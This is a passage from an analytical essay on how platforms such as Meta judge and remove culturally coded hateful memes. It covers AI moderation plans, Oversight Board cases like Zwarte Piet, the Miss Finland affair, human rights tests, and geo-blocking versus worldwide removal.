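or 0.25% of the time. (The 5% is invented.) But if a picture depends on a local reference that neither reviewer knows, their mistakes are not unrelated. Both will probably misread it in the same way, so the second check adds little. Two reviewers from different countries, or one from the country where the picture was first posted, would be a better safeguard for memes like this one.

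Mistakes may also spread between companies. In a comment on the case, CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, pointed out that Meta takes part in a shared hash database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. CDT thought the police cartoon probably did not qualify for that database. But a picture that one company mistook for terrorist propaganda might qualify.

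The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked picture if users often win appeals against its removal, set a time limit for removing harmless pictures from the bank, and publish its error rates for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists the first recommendation as "implementing in part".

The opposite mistake is also possible, though fewer people would notice it. If reviewers wrongly mark a hateful meme as harmless, the software can ignore every later copy. Because nothing is removed, no one receives a removal notice that would give them a reason to appeal. Something similar happened to the reports about the Knin cartoon.

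### Will AI do 90% of the moderation?

Meta reportedly plans to give AI 90% of moderation tasks, but only for certain types of content. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) states this limit in its first sentence, though not in its headline. Meta (2026) gave no percentage when it announced the change in March. It said it would introduce the new systems over several years, and only where they consistently did better than its existing methods.

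Good arguments support the change. A human reviewer may know Croatia well and India not at all, whereas one model can cover both to some extent. Meta can increase a model's capacity in a language much faster than it can hire speakers. A model could also analyse each copy of a picture together with the surrounding text, so it might detect that a user had posted a banked meme to criticise it.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues mention other benefits, namely fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and less disturbing work for moderators. They think these benefits depend on Meta publishing its test results, including how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

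Meta's models learn partly from human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals, according to heise online. This would help in the Colombian case, because 210 of those decisions were right. In the Croatian case, reviewers had examined the video about 40 times without finding a violation, so a model trained on their decisions would learn to leave such videos up. Training on past decisions can make a model as good as the reviewers and more consistent, but it doesn't give the model local knowledge that the reviewers lacked or didn't use.

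Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work but recently told its staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Tests with Bluesky's rules found that two models can interpret the same policy differently, so the switch could change which memes stay up even if Meta's policy stays the same. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes a critical gap of this kind between platforms' written rules and how AI enforces them.

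New codes also cause problems for both lists and models. In one Instagram video, a juice box emoji stands for Jews, because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. CyberWell included the video in its October 2026 submission to the Oversight Board. The pun works only in English, so a reviewer or model that translated the emoji into Arabic as a drink would miss the insult. The rest of this video makes the meaning clear, because it shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The same emoji would be much harder to interpret under a photograph of a family at a picnic.

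In February 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis to abuse Black people. CyberWell reported that the Board also recommended that Meta audit its training data and update it regularly. Regular updates would help with established codes, but not in the first days after an event like the Cologne assaults, when the meaning is new and there are no past decisions to learn from.

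### Objections from South Asia

Some of the strongest criticism of Meta's plan comes from South Asia, where hatred on Facebook has accompanied serious violence. In *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, connects the plan with 8,000 job cuts that Meta announced in May 2026, some of them in safety teams. APC fears that Meta is getting rid of local expertise in a region where it never had enough.

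Anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook in Sri Lanka before and during riots in 2018 that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. A consultancy that Meta hired to investigate found the company had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language. Meta apologised two years later. APC likewise blames Meta's lack of investment in people who knew the language and the context in Myanmar, which more than 700,000 Rohingya fled in 2017.

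APC also gives a more recent example from 2024, when investigators submitted 22 advertisements in English and four Indian languages to Meta that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination. Meta approved 14 of them, and another three after small changes that left the message intact. In Pakistan, according to APC, many Urdu posts that incite violence stay up even after users report them.

These failures are good evidence that a platform with too little local knowledge can be dangerous. They are weaker evidence that AI will make things worse, since most of them happened when Meta relied on older software and too few people. Meta had only two Sinhala reviewers, so even a mediocre model might have found posts that nobody had time to look at. Meta's published test results don't show whether today's models would recognise incitement in Sinhala, because they cover things like scams and impersonation.

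Some of the failures involved posts that were easy to understand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Meta had been reluctant to enforce its rules against several politicians from India's ruling party, the BJP. One of them had explicitly promoted violence against Rohingya refugees. A model might treat a politician's post like anyone else's, but a Meta employee who is unwilling to offend the Indian government can overrule the model as easily as they can overrule a human moderator.

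The job cuts may matter more than the models. Regional staff propose new slurs for the lists and can recognise a new symbol before it appears in any training data. Someone also has to notice when a model starts to misclassify a local joke, because a fall in complaints might only mean that users have given up reporting. Meta says that experts will train and check its systems. If few of them know Sri Lanka or Bihar, the model could make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

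### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked for public comments on how companies should use large language models to moderate content. It wants to know how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and when a model should pass a post to a person. It also asks for research on content with images, on languages with little training data, and on ways to test and audit the systems. The Board will issue recommendations for the whole industry, but it does not seem to have published them by early December 2026.

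Testing a model's knowledge of local references may not be enough. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, a separate Oversight Board study from July 2026, examined widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that some were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The study looked at what models write, not at which posts they would remove. But if the same reluctance affected moderation, a model might understand a joke about the Turkish government and still be too quick to delete it.

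Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new system, so the October inquiry could produce the first outside evidence of how the system handles local memes. It is uncertain how much of that evidence the public will see. In the Colombian case, the Board knew how many copies of the cartoon Meta had deleted but was not allowed to disclose the number.

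## Whose reading should decide whether a meme is hateful?

No single group's reading should decide. Most people in a country may see nothing hateful in a meme that harms a minority living there, so a majority verdict can't show that the meme is harmless. The people it targets usually know more about the harm, but they often disagree with each other. The most defensible approach is probably for moderators to apply one standard of harm to everyone, using evidence from the place where the meme circulates and from the people it is about.

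### Seeing no hate and doing no harm

Surveys of annotators can show whether most people in a country see hate in a meme, but not whether the meme does harm there. To test for harm, researchers would have to study the group the meme is about. They might check whether children from that group face more bullying when such memes are popular, or whether adults stop wearing religious clothing in public. Neither Multi3Hate nor CREHate measured anything like this.

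Sometimes people see no hate in a meme because the prejudice behind it is so common. Suppose most people in a country believe that a minority steals, and a popular meme jokes about hiding the silver when someone from that minority visits. Most annotators there might call it a harmless joke. But the belief would make it hard for members of the minority to find a job or rent a flat, and the meme would help sustain that belief. In a country where nobody has met this minority, annotators might well call the meme hateful, although it could do little harm there.

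In *Dignity and Defamation*, based on lectures from 2009, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the word "hate" misleads because it draws attention to the speaker's feelings. He is concerned with how lasting, public material affects the people it describes. Posters that call a minority criminals or animals convey to its members, and everyone else, that they are not equal citizens. They take away what Waldron calls assurance, a person's confidence that she can go about her life without facing abuse, discrimination or violence because of her race or religion. His later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, describes this as knowing that one "can count on being treated justly".

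Nobody can provide this assurance alone, since it depends on how nearly everyone behaves. A street covered in posters will damage it, though a single poster may not damage it much. Waldron was writing about leaflets and lamp posts, but the argument applies at least as well to memes, which thousands of people may copy.

Waldron separates this harm from offence. A claim that all Muslims are terrorists attacks the standing of Muslims as citizens. An insult to the Prophet Muhammad may upset them just as much, but it attacks a belief, and Waldron doesn't think the law should protect people from that. He admits the distinction is delicate, because someone who sees an attack on her group may feel frightened, humiliated and offended at once.

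Waldron's account is hard to test. He doesn't try to show that laws against hate speech reduce discrimination or violence, and says their immediate aim is to reduce visible hatred. So it is difficult to know whether a particular meme has damaged anyone's assurance, or by how much.

### Five votes and a minority

Majority voting makes harm to a minority easy to miss. If one annotator in ten belongs to the group a meme targets, the chance that a random panel of five has no member of that group is

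0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Another 33% of panels have exactly one member, whom the other four can always outvote. The group has a majority of the seats on fewer than 1% of panels.

Adding annotators makes it more likely that the majority will outvote the minority, because a larger panel reflects majority opinion more accurately. Suppose that everyone in the group, which is 10% of the population, finds a meme hateful, and so do 30% of other people. Then 37% of the population finds it hateful (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37). A randomly chosen panel of five would label the meme hateful about 27% of the time, but a panel of 101 would do so less than 1% of the time.

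Multi3Hate probably had some memes rated by panels that included no one from the group the meme was about. About 21% of its Indian annotators were Muslim, so 31% of random five-person Indian panels would have had no Muslim member, even for jokes about Islam. If one annotator in a hundred was transgender, 95% of the panels rating memes about transgender people would have had no transgender member.

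A "not hate speech" label from the German group therefore shows only that most of the German annotators saw no hate in the meme, which falls well short of showing that it is harmless in Germany. Researchers could record the targeted group's answers separately, and a platform that used jury learning could reserve seats for members of that group, but somebody would still have to decide how much their answers should count.

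### What the poster meant and what viewers understood

One answer is that a meme is hateful if the person who posted it meant to attack a group. This fits how people usually assign blame. A woman who shares a swastika for Diwali has done nothing wrong, no matter how a stranger in Berlin reads it, and telling her that she had posted hate speech would be false and insulting. Intention also separates satire from the statements it mocks, as in the "two buttons" meme about Turkey.

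Moderators can't see intentions, and people who post threats can lie about theirs. Intentions may also differ among the person who takes a meme's picture, the one who writes its caption and the thousands who share the result. Even if a poster sincerely denies meaning harm, the meme may still cause it. Some laws therefore offer an alternative to proving intention. As Waldron notes, Britain's Public Order Act of 1986 covers threatening, abusive or insulting material if the person sharing it intends to stir up racial hatred, or if hatred is a likely result in the circumstances.

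The poster's intention seems more relevant to how a platform treats them than to whether the meme stays up. A platform could delete a post and explain why, without recording a violation against someone who evidently meant no harm.

Moderators could instead ask what viewers understood. An image of a cauliflower can threaten Muslims only if somebody connects it with the Logain massacre. Comments and user reports, like those on the Knin cartoon, can show whether people have made such a connection. Platforms can collect these much more easily than they can find out what an author was thinking.

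Choosing which audience to rely on is difficult. If an account with 500 followers uses a code that only its followers know, an average user will see nothing wrong, and the followers may like the meme. A majority that shares a stereotype can also understand a meme fully and still call it harmless. Viewers can tell a moderator what a meme communicates, but the moderator still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

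### Asking the people targeted

The best argument for asking the people a meme targets is that they live with the results. Waldron complains that American lawyers tend to discuss whether they themselves can tolerate ideas they hate, when the people who have to live with those ideas are the targets and their children. Targets also tend to know things that others miss, such as which insults usually accompany a joke or what happened the last time it was popular.

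But they are often divided too, as the research on reclaimed slurs found. If a platform gave every member of a group a veto, it would remove a great deal. Suppose that 20% of a group find a meme hateful and the platform asks 20 of them. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

or 99%. If the platform followed the group's majority instead, it would repeat the original problem on a smaller scale, because Muslim women, for example, might lose a vote among Muslims about a joke concerning headscarves.

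Before asking the people a meme targets whether it is hateful, somebody also has to decide who they are. The target was unclear in the Multi3Hate meme about lending money to Greece. A Turkish nationalist might say the "two buttons" meme attacks Turks, while many Armenians would see it as support for their side.

It makes more sense to treat reports from targeted people as evidence of harm than as votes on whether a meme is hateful. If several parents describe classmates using a meme to taunt their children, a moderator has evidence of harm even if other parents have seen nothing like it.

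### One standard for everyone

The main argument for a single standard is equality. An Asian child in Helsinki should have the same protection from abuse as one in Seattle, whether or not her neighbours recognise that a joke is racist.

One objection is that somebody has to write the standard, and a global platform's rules are likely to reflect the concerns of its home country. Even democracies that ban hate speech define it differently, as a review of Waldron's book in The New York Review of Books points out.

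Other critics reject such bans altogether. *Hatred, Dignity, and Freedom of Expression*, a book chapter responding to Waldron, argues that the American refusal to ban hate speech follows from a moral principle of free expression as well as the country's constitution. It calls the laws Waldron defends "profoundly demeaning" for any country that adopts them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects to hate speech bans on democratic grounds. He argues that a majority can fairly make racists obey a law against racial discrimination only if they were free to argue against it. Waldron replies that a ban with enough safeguards takes very little legitimacy away from other laws. He adds that bans should cover only settled questions, such as race, and not current controversies.

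These objections concern criminal law. A platform that deletes a meme doesn't put anyone in prison, and the author can publish it elsewhere, although a very large platform can still affect a national debate. Waldron's point about settled questions is of limited help to moderators, because people can agree that racial equality is settled and still disagree about whether a particular symbol violates it.

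### Zwarte Piet

The Dutch celebrate the feast of Sinterklaas in early December. His helper, Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), is traditionally played by a white person with a blackened face and an Afro wig. On 5 December 2020, a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a young child meeting Sinterklaas and two Piets, one of whom puts a hat on the child's head. The video isn't a meme, but it raises the same question. It had fewer than 1,000 views, and most of the reactions were likes. One Dutch user reported it for hate speech, and Facebook removed it the next day.

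The user's intention and most viewers' reactions were both reasons to leave the video up. The user said that the post was for their child and that "the color does not matter", and the Oversight Board had no reason to doubt their sincerity. But in August 2020 Facebook had introduced a worldwide ban on blackface caricatures of Black people, except in posts that condemned the practice or raised awareness of it. All other blackface counted as an attack, whatever the user intended.

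In the Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*, the majority upheld the removal, relying heavily on evidence from the Netherlands. The Dutch Ombudsman for Children had found that portrayals of Zwarte Piet can contribute to bullying and exclusion of Black children. Some Black children reportedly felt unsafe at home during the festival and were afraid to go to school. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination had found that many people of African descent experience the character as a vestige of slavery. The majority thought that many such posts together would create a degrading environment for Black people on Facebook, even if each user meant well. This reasoning is close to Waldron's argument about posters in a street.

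A minority of the Board thought the evidence did not connect this video closely enough with any harm. The whole Board agreed that protecting people from feeling offended is not a legitimate reason to restrict speech, and the minority found it hard to distinguish a rule based on cumulative harm from one that does this. They also worried that Facebook's power could distort, or even replace, a debate within Dutch democracy.

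The minority also complained about who had been consulted. Facebook had spoken to more than 60 experts, civil society groups and others about its policy on stereotypes, but the minority wanted to know more about the company's work in countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. The Board's own consultation had a similar weakness, since 15 of its 22 public comments came from the United States and Canada and only seven from Europe.

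The majority had good evidence that the tradition harms some Black children in the Netherlands, regardless of what most Dutch people think of it. Their evidence about Facebook was weaker, because a child who is afraid to go to school is presumably afraid of what will happen there, and deleting family videos does not directly change that. But the rule also restricted users fairly little, because they could still post videos of Piets without blackface, which a growing number of Dutch organisations were promoting.

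The Oversight Board asked Facebook to explain the reasons for its rule to users. In *Oversight Board Selects Case on Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), Facebook announced new wording that defines hate speech as an attack on people "rather than concepts or institutions". Waldron similarly distinguishes between Muslims and their beliefs. This distinction doesn't settle the Zwarte Piet case, because his defenders see a character in a story, while his critics see a caricature of Black people.

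### Miss Finland

In late November 2025 a photograph of the reigning Miss Finland, Sarah Dzafce, spread on social media. It showed her pulling at the corners of her eyes, with a caption in Finnish that meant "eating with a Chinese". According to the Associated Press' *A photo of Miss Finland sparks racist accusations and furor across Asia* (2025), Dzafce said she was trying to relieve a headache, and that a friend wrote the caption and shared the picture without consulting her. She apologised on 8 December and lost her title a few days later.

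Three politicians from the Finns Party, a right-wing party in the governing coalition, then posted pictures of themselves making the same gesture. One of them, Juho Eerola, added "Je suis Sarah!", according to Bluewin's *"Je suis Sarah!" Miss Finland loses crown after racism scandal*. The party's leader, Riikka Purra, said they had only wanted to highlight the absurdity of the debate. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo apologised to several Asian countries, and Japan's government told the Finnish authorities it was concerned.

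Judging by intention gives different answers for different copies of almost the same picture. If Dzafce's account is true, she did not mean to mock anyone, although her friend may have. The politicians knew how people had understood the gesture and repeated it anyway. Yang (2025) reported in *Finnish PM apologizes over posts by lawmakers* that one of them, Sebastian Tynkkynen, still said it was not meant to hurt anyone's feelings. Someone can sincerely have another purpose, such as supporting a friend, and also know that people will be hurt.

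Opinion about the picture seems to have been divided within Finland, not only between Finns and Asians. No survey seems to have asked the Finnish public, but Sharma (2026) writes in *Sarah Dzafce menetti mielestään missikruunun asiasta, johon ei ollut syyllistynyt*, an interview with Dzafce, that many people in Finland were shocked, while others would have treated the matter with humour or at most as a small slip. The Finnish news site MTV Uutiset reported that critics called Dzafce's apology insincere.

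Many of the people targeted also live in Finland. Finns of Asian background told the Finnish media that the picture echoed stereotypes they faced in daily life, according to NextShark's *Finland PM apologizes to Asian nations after lawmakers’ slant-eye gestures*. One of them, Jiafu Zhong, did not want young relatives to see the politicians' pictures. A Japanese man living in Finland started a petition for an investigation into anti-Asian discrimination, and by 18 December it had more than 33,000 signatures.

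If assurance is what matters, the photographs probably did more harm in Finland than in Japan. A woman in Tokyo may find them insulting, but they don't threaten her position in Japanese society. A child of Chinese parents in Helsinki may have classmates who copy the gesture, and now knows that some members of parliament think it is funny. Whether a group is marginalised depends on the country, as a bilingual participant in Multi3Hate noted. A meme can therefore be most harmful in a country where most people see nothing wrong with it.

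Protests from abroad put pressure on Finland. Some people called for boycotts of the country and its largest airline, Finnair, which said the scandal had hurt its international business. The reaction would probably have been much smaller if the joke had been about Roma people, who have no government or large national market behind them. So the amount of protest is also a poor measure of harm.

The affair came up again in August 2026, when experts from the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination questioned the Finnish government (UN Geneva, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Welcome Finland’s*, 2026). The Committee then expressed concern about the prevalence of racist hate speech in Finland and asked the government to speed up a reform of its criminal code (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial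 Discrimination issues recommendations to Finland*, 2026).

### Human rights standards

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, is the closest thing they have to a common standard. Article 19 protects freedom of expression, including deeply offensive expression. A state may restrict it only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and as far as necessary. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

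The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) held expert workshops in 2011 and 2012 on how the two articles fit together, which led to OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013). The plan includes a six-part test for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime. All six parts must point that way, as a one-page summary from OHCHR (2022) explains. The next table gives a rough application to the two cases:

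| Part of the test | Zwarte Piet video | Finnish politicians' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Discrimination linked to the tradition | A public argument about anti-Asian racism |
| Speaker | A private user | Elected members of a governing party |
| Intent | To share a child's happy moment | By their account, to support Dzafce |
| Content and form | Blackface, with no call to action | A mocking gesture, with no call to action |
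| Extent | Fewer than 1,000 views | International news coverage |
| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | Low from this post alone | Probably low from these posts alone |

Neither case seems to meet the test. The Oversight Board agreed that international law would protect the Zwarte Piet video from a state ban, and the politicians' pictures fall short at least on intent and likelihood.

OHCHR describes context as the social and political situation when someone made and spread the statement. Local facts are therefore part of the judgement, but the standard stays the same everywhere. A picture of a cauliflower can be a threat in Bihar because of the Logain massacre, and a moderator can recognise this without assuming that people in Bihar define a threat differently. A standard that was itself local would accept a joke about a minority because most people in the country do.

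No single reading is enough to meet the test. Neither a hateful intention nor the distress of the people targeted makes a post criminal if nobody is likely to act on it. The six parts do not include whether most people in the country approve of the statement.

But the Rabat test is for states that want to punish someone, and a platform's rules can be stricter. According to the Oversight Board, the UN's expert on freedom of expression has said that companies may remove hate speech that falls below the threshold for incitement if they explain in advance why their rule differs from the one for states. The Board's majority thought Facebook's blackface rule was justified on these terms. The minority did not think a general psychological effect on Black people was enough to justify removing a post that stopped short of incitement. Both sides asked the same questions from human rights law about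 the video but disagreed about how much proof of harm a platform needs before it deletes something.

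## Should a meme be removed everywhere or only where it is read as hateful?

Whether to remove a meme everywhere depends mostly on what people in other countries would lose. A platform can remove a coded threat that merely puzzles foreigners everywhere without others losing much. But if a meme makes a different and legitimate point abroad, the platform should usually block it only in the country where it does harm. The main danger of blocking by country is that a platform may end up enforcing what the government there wants, which can be very different from protecting people.

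### Four options

Meta removes posts worldwide if they break its hateful conduct rule. It can do this even when no law forbids the post, because users accept the company's rules when they open an account. A court can also order worldwide removal, though this is more controversial.

Geo-blocking hides content from users in some countries but not others. The platform usually estimates a user's location from their IP address, a number that identifies their internet connection. Companies mainly use geo-blocking for posts that break a national law but not their own rules. In its July 2026 study of AI models, the Oversight Board describes geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to obey national laws that fall short of international human rights standards, since everyone else can still see the post.

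A platform can also put a warning over a meme or show it to fewer people. Meta does both under its own rules, and a French court once ordered Yahoo's French site to post a warning. Finally, a platform can leave the meme alone, as Meta does when its reviewers can't tell whether a post attacks a protected group. A platform needs no legal basis for this unless a law or a court requires it to act.

Whether Meta removes a meme everywhere or only in one country can depend on the grounds on which a government reports it. If a government tells Meta that a meme breaks national law, Meta may hide it in that country. If the government instead reports the meme for breaking Meta's own rules, and Meta agrees, Meta removes it worldwide. The Board has therefore asked Meta to publish separate figures for these two kinds of request. It also asked Meta to tell users when a government requested a removal, which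 the company began doing in 2024.

### Laws on Nazi symbols

National laws already make the same picture legal in one country and criminal in another. Nazi symbols are the clearest example:

| Country | Public display of a Nazi swastika |
|---|---|
| Germany | A crime, with exceptions for art, education and images that condemn Nazism |
| France | A crime, with exceptions such as historical films |
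| Canada | A crime if the person displaying it wilfully promotes hatred against a group |
| Finland | No specific ban, but courts have punished its use at a neo-Nazi march as agitation against a population group |
| Japan | No ban |
| United States | Generally protected by the constitution |

The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) made it a crime to wilfully promote hatred by displaying certain symbols in a public place, punishable by up to two years in prison. The symbols include the Nazi swastika, the SS bolts, a noose, and any symbol used mainly by a listed terrorist group. The Act provides defences for journalism, education and art, and for people who display a symbol in good faith to get hateful material removed. The provisions came into force on 18 July, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

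The Act calls the Nazi symbol a "Hakenkreuz", its German name, and never uses the word "swastika". New India Abroad reported that CoHNA, a Hindu organisation, asked for this wording during consultations because the swastika is sacred to Hindus, Jains and Buddhists. The offence also covers close lookalikes, but a family that posts a swastika for Diwali would not commit it because they aren't promoting hatred.

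These laws do not always match how people read a meme. Suppose someone pastes a swastika armband onto a photograph of a strict headteacher, as a joke about homework. Hardly anyone would think the meme attacks an ethnic or religious group, but it might still be illegal in Germany. In Canada it would almost certainly be legal, because it does not promote hatred. Conversely, a meme that nearly all Americans consider hateful can be legal in the United States. A platform that geo-blocks only what national law forbids will therefore hide some memes that few people find hateful and leave up others that most people do.

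It is also unclear how far Canada's offence applies to memes. The Act refers to displays "in any public place" and doesn't mention the internet, so a court may have to decide whether a Facebook page counts as one.

### France against Yahoo

The first famous attempt to apply one country's law to a global website also concerned Nazi symbols. In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism group, complained to the American company Yahoo that its auction site offered hundreds of Nazi objects every day. Yahoo had a separate French site that followed French law, but anyone in France could still visit the American one. LICRA and a French union of Jewish students sued in Paris.

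The French court ordered Yahoo in May 2000 to make the auctions inaccessible from France, according to the US Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruling in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006). The order did not restrict what people elsewhere could see. Yahoo's French subsidiary also had to warn users that they could face legal action if they viewed banned material through the American site.

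Yahoo objected that it had no technical means of complying fully, so the court consulted three experts. They reported that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France and already did so to show them advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking visitors to the Nazi auctions for their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%. The third doubted that enough visitors would answer truthfully. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

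In early 2001 Yahoo banned auctions of items that could promote or glorify hateful groups. The company said that this had nothing to do with the French orders. Americans also lost access to these auctions, which were legal in the United States and which the French court had not tried to hide from them. A copy of *Mein Kampf* and stamps and coins with swastikas remained on sale.

Yahoo had meanwhile asked an American court to declare the French orders unenforceable. It won in 2001 on free speech grounds, but in 2006 the appeal court dismissed the case by six votes to five. Three of the six judges thought the dispute was premature, and the other three thought American courts had no jurisdiction over the French groups. The court never settled whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, would block such an order, but it did point out that American courts don't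 generally enforce foreign fines. The French court had still not imposed any penalty at the time of the appeal ruling. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2006, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc. v. UEJF and LICRA*.

Yahoo's technical argument is weaker now that geo-blocking is routine. But a user in France can still get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes her appear to be in another country.

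### An Austrian insult and a worldwide order

Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the Greens in the Austrian parliament, went further than the French groups had and wanted insulting comments about her removed from Facebook worldwide. Facebook had complied with an earlier order by hiding them only from users in Austria, according to the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court what European law allowed.

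The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) that EU law does not stop national courts from ordering a platform to remove a comment worldwide, as long as they respect international law. Courts can also order the platform to remove identical comments and, in some circumstances, equivalent ones.

Nine days earlier, the same court had ruled on the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain search results about themselves removed. EU law required Google to remove the results only from versions of its search engine accessible in the EU, according to Zalnieriute (2020), in *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*. The two rulings are compatible because the Google ruling is about what EU law requires, while the Facebook ruling is about what it permits. *Monitoring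 duties of platform operators* (2019) also finds them compatible, citing the argument of the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, that the public interest in having access to information varies from one country to another.

Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reported that critics accused the court of letting the EU countries with the most restrictive laws set speech standards for everyone. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 reduces this risk. Under the act, an authority that orders a platform to act against illegal content must limit the order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary. Authorities can still issue worldwide orders, but they need a reason for going beyond their own borders.

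The case was about a politician's reputation, not hate speech. The rule on equivalent content would also be awkward to apply to memes. According to EUbusiness, the differences between the original and the equivalent content must be small enough that the platform doesn't have to make its own assessment. An exact copy of a meme would meet that condition, but the same template with a new caption often would not, since the caption can change the meaning completely.

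### A sum with a million views

An invented example shows why geo-blocking can look attractive. A meme has 1,000,000 views, 100,000 of them in country A. In A, 80% of viewers read it as hateful because it refers to a local massacre. Elsewhere, only 5% do. If each view is a different person, 80,000 people in A and 45,000 elsewhere (0.05 × 900,000) read it as hateful, or 125,000 in total.

| Action | Hateful readings prevented | Harmless readings hidden |
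|---|---|---|
| Block in A | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Remove elsewhere as well | 45,000 more | 855,000 more |
| Total for worldwide removal | 125,000 | 875,000 |

Blocking the meme only in A prevents 64% of the hateful readings and hides 2% of the harmless ones that removing it everywhere would hide. In A, blocking hides one harmless reading for every four hateful ones it prevents, compared with 19 harmless readings for each hateful one elsewhere.

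People will disagree about how bad a hateful reading is compared with the loss of a harmless one, but in this example they can disagree a lot and still reach the same decision. Geo-blocking is the best of the three choices for anyone who thinks a hateful reading is more than a quarter as bad as the loss of a harmless one, but less than 19 times as bad.

Showing the meme to fewer people everywhere works less well than geo-blocking it in A. If the platform halved the meme's audience everywhere, it would prevent 62,500 hateful readings but also 437,500 harmless ones. A geo-block that stopped only 90% of viewers in A would prevent 72,000 hateful readings and far fewer harmless ones.

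But the result depends on the large gap between 80% and 5%. Most disputed memes probably divide people within countries as well as between them, as they divided the Multi3Hate annotators. If instead 60% of viewers in A and 40% elsewhere read a meme as hateful, blocking it in A would prevent 60,000 of 420,000 hateful readings, or about 14%. Geo-blocking is useful for memes with a sharply local meaning, like the one about New Year in Cologne, but does little about memes that are contentious everywhere.

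A platform won't know these percentages either. It could survey people in each country, but few memes stay popular long enough to make that worthwhile. A moderator would have to guess them from comments, reports and what local staff know about the reference.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts every hateful reading equally, although some do much more harm than others. Most of the 80,000 people in A who recognise the insult may belong to the majority and simply disapprove of it. The 5% elsewhere could include many survivors of the massacre who fled abroad, and their children.

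Suppose that the targeted group accounts for 10% of the hateful readings in A and 60% of those elsewhere, and that a reading by one of its members does ten times as much harm as anyone else's. The harm in A is then

8,000 × 10 + 72,000 = 152,000

and the harm elsewhere is

27,000 × 10 + 18,000 = 288,000

On these figures, blocking the meme in A prevents only about 35% of the harm, instead of 64%. The people a meme targets don't all live where its meaning is best known. For example, a block in India would not protect a Muslim family from Bihar that has moved to London.

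Harmless readings also differ in value. A Brazilian who sees a cauliflower on an Indian milestone and has no idea what it means loses almost nothing when a platform removes the picture. Counting her reading among 855,000 harmless ones makes worldwide removal look much more harmful than it is. Hong Kong protesters, however, used Pepe the Frog to express a message of their own. They would lose a political symbol if platforms removed their pictures of him because Americans associated him with white nationalism.

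Whether a platform should remove a meme everywhere depends on why foreign viewers find it harmless. If they have missed a threat, removing it everywhere does little harm, but if they see a different message in it, removal suppresses that message too. For the swastika, which has two separate histories, it is often better to judge how each post uses the symbol than to set a rule for each country, so a Diwali greeting with a swastika can stay up in Berlin and a neo-Nazi poster can be removed in Delhi.

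Someone outside A can also save the meme and send it to a friend in A, who posts it again. Image-matching software can block exact copies, but it can't detect the meme in private messages on other services. In most cases these copies may not matter much, but if the meme is helping to organise attacks, a few in the right group chat could be enough to cause harm.

The best reason to remove a meme everywhere, rather than only block it locally, is that it might lead to violence. The sum counts a reader who feels threatened and a reader who likes the threat as two hateful readings, but the second might act on it. Violence is also too serious to be given the same weight as a hidden joke. If there is credible evidence that a meme encourages attacks in A, a platform should remove it everywhere, because people abroad can send it back to A, raise money for the attackers or encourage them. The evidence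 should be about that particular meme, because otherwise any government could have a joke removed worldwide by calling it dangerous.

A warning screen does little against a threatening meme. It may spare some viewers an unpleasant surprise, but people who want to see the meme can click through, and its targets still know it is there.

### TikTok's rules for Turkey

The most serious objection to local standards is that they can become the government's standards, or a company's guess about what the government would like. If most viewers in Turkey read the "two buttons" meme about the Armenian genocide as an attack on Turks, a local standard would favor blocking it there, and Turkish users would lose a joke about their own government.

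Leaked documents reported by the Guardian in September 2019 showed that TikTok, for example, had several sets of moderation guidelines. According to PinkNews' *TikTok censored all positive LGBT content in countries deemed conservative* (2019), a section on homosexuality in a "strict" set banned pictures of same-sex couples holding hands, touching or kissing, and reports about gay groups.

The rules for Turkey went well beyond Turkish law. The Next Web (2019) reported that they also banned depictions of Jesus, angels, Gandhi and adults drinking alcohol, none of which was illegal there. Homosexuality has not been a crime in Turkey since the mid-19th century, according to Middle East Eye.

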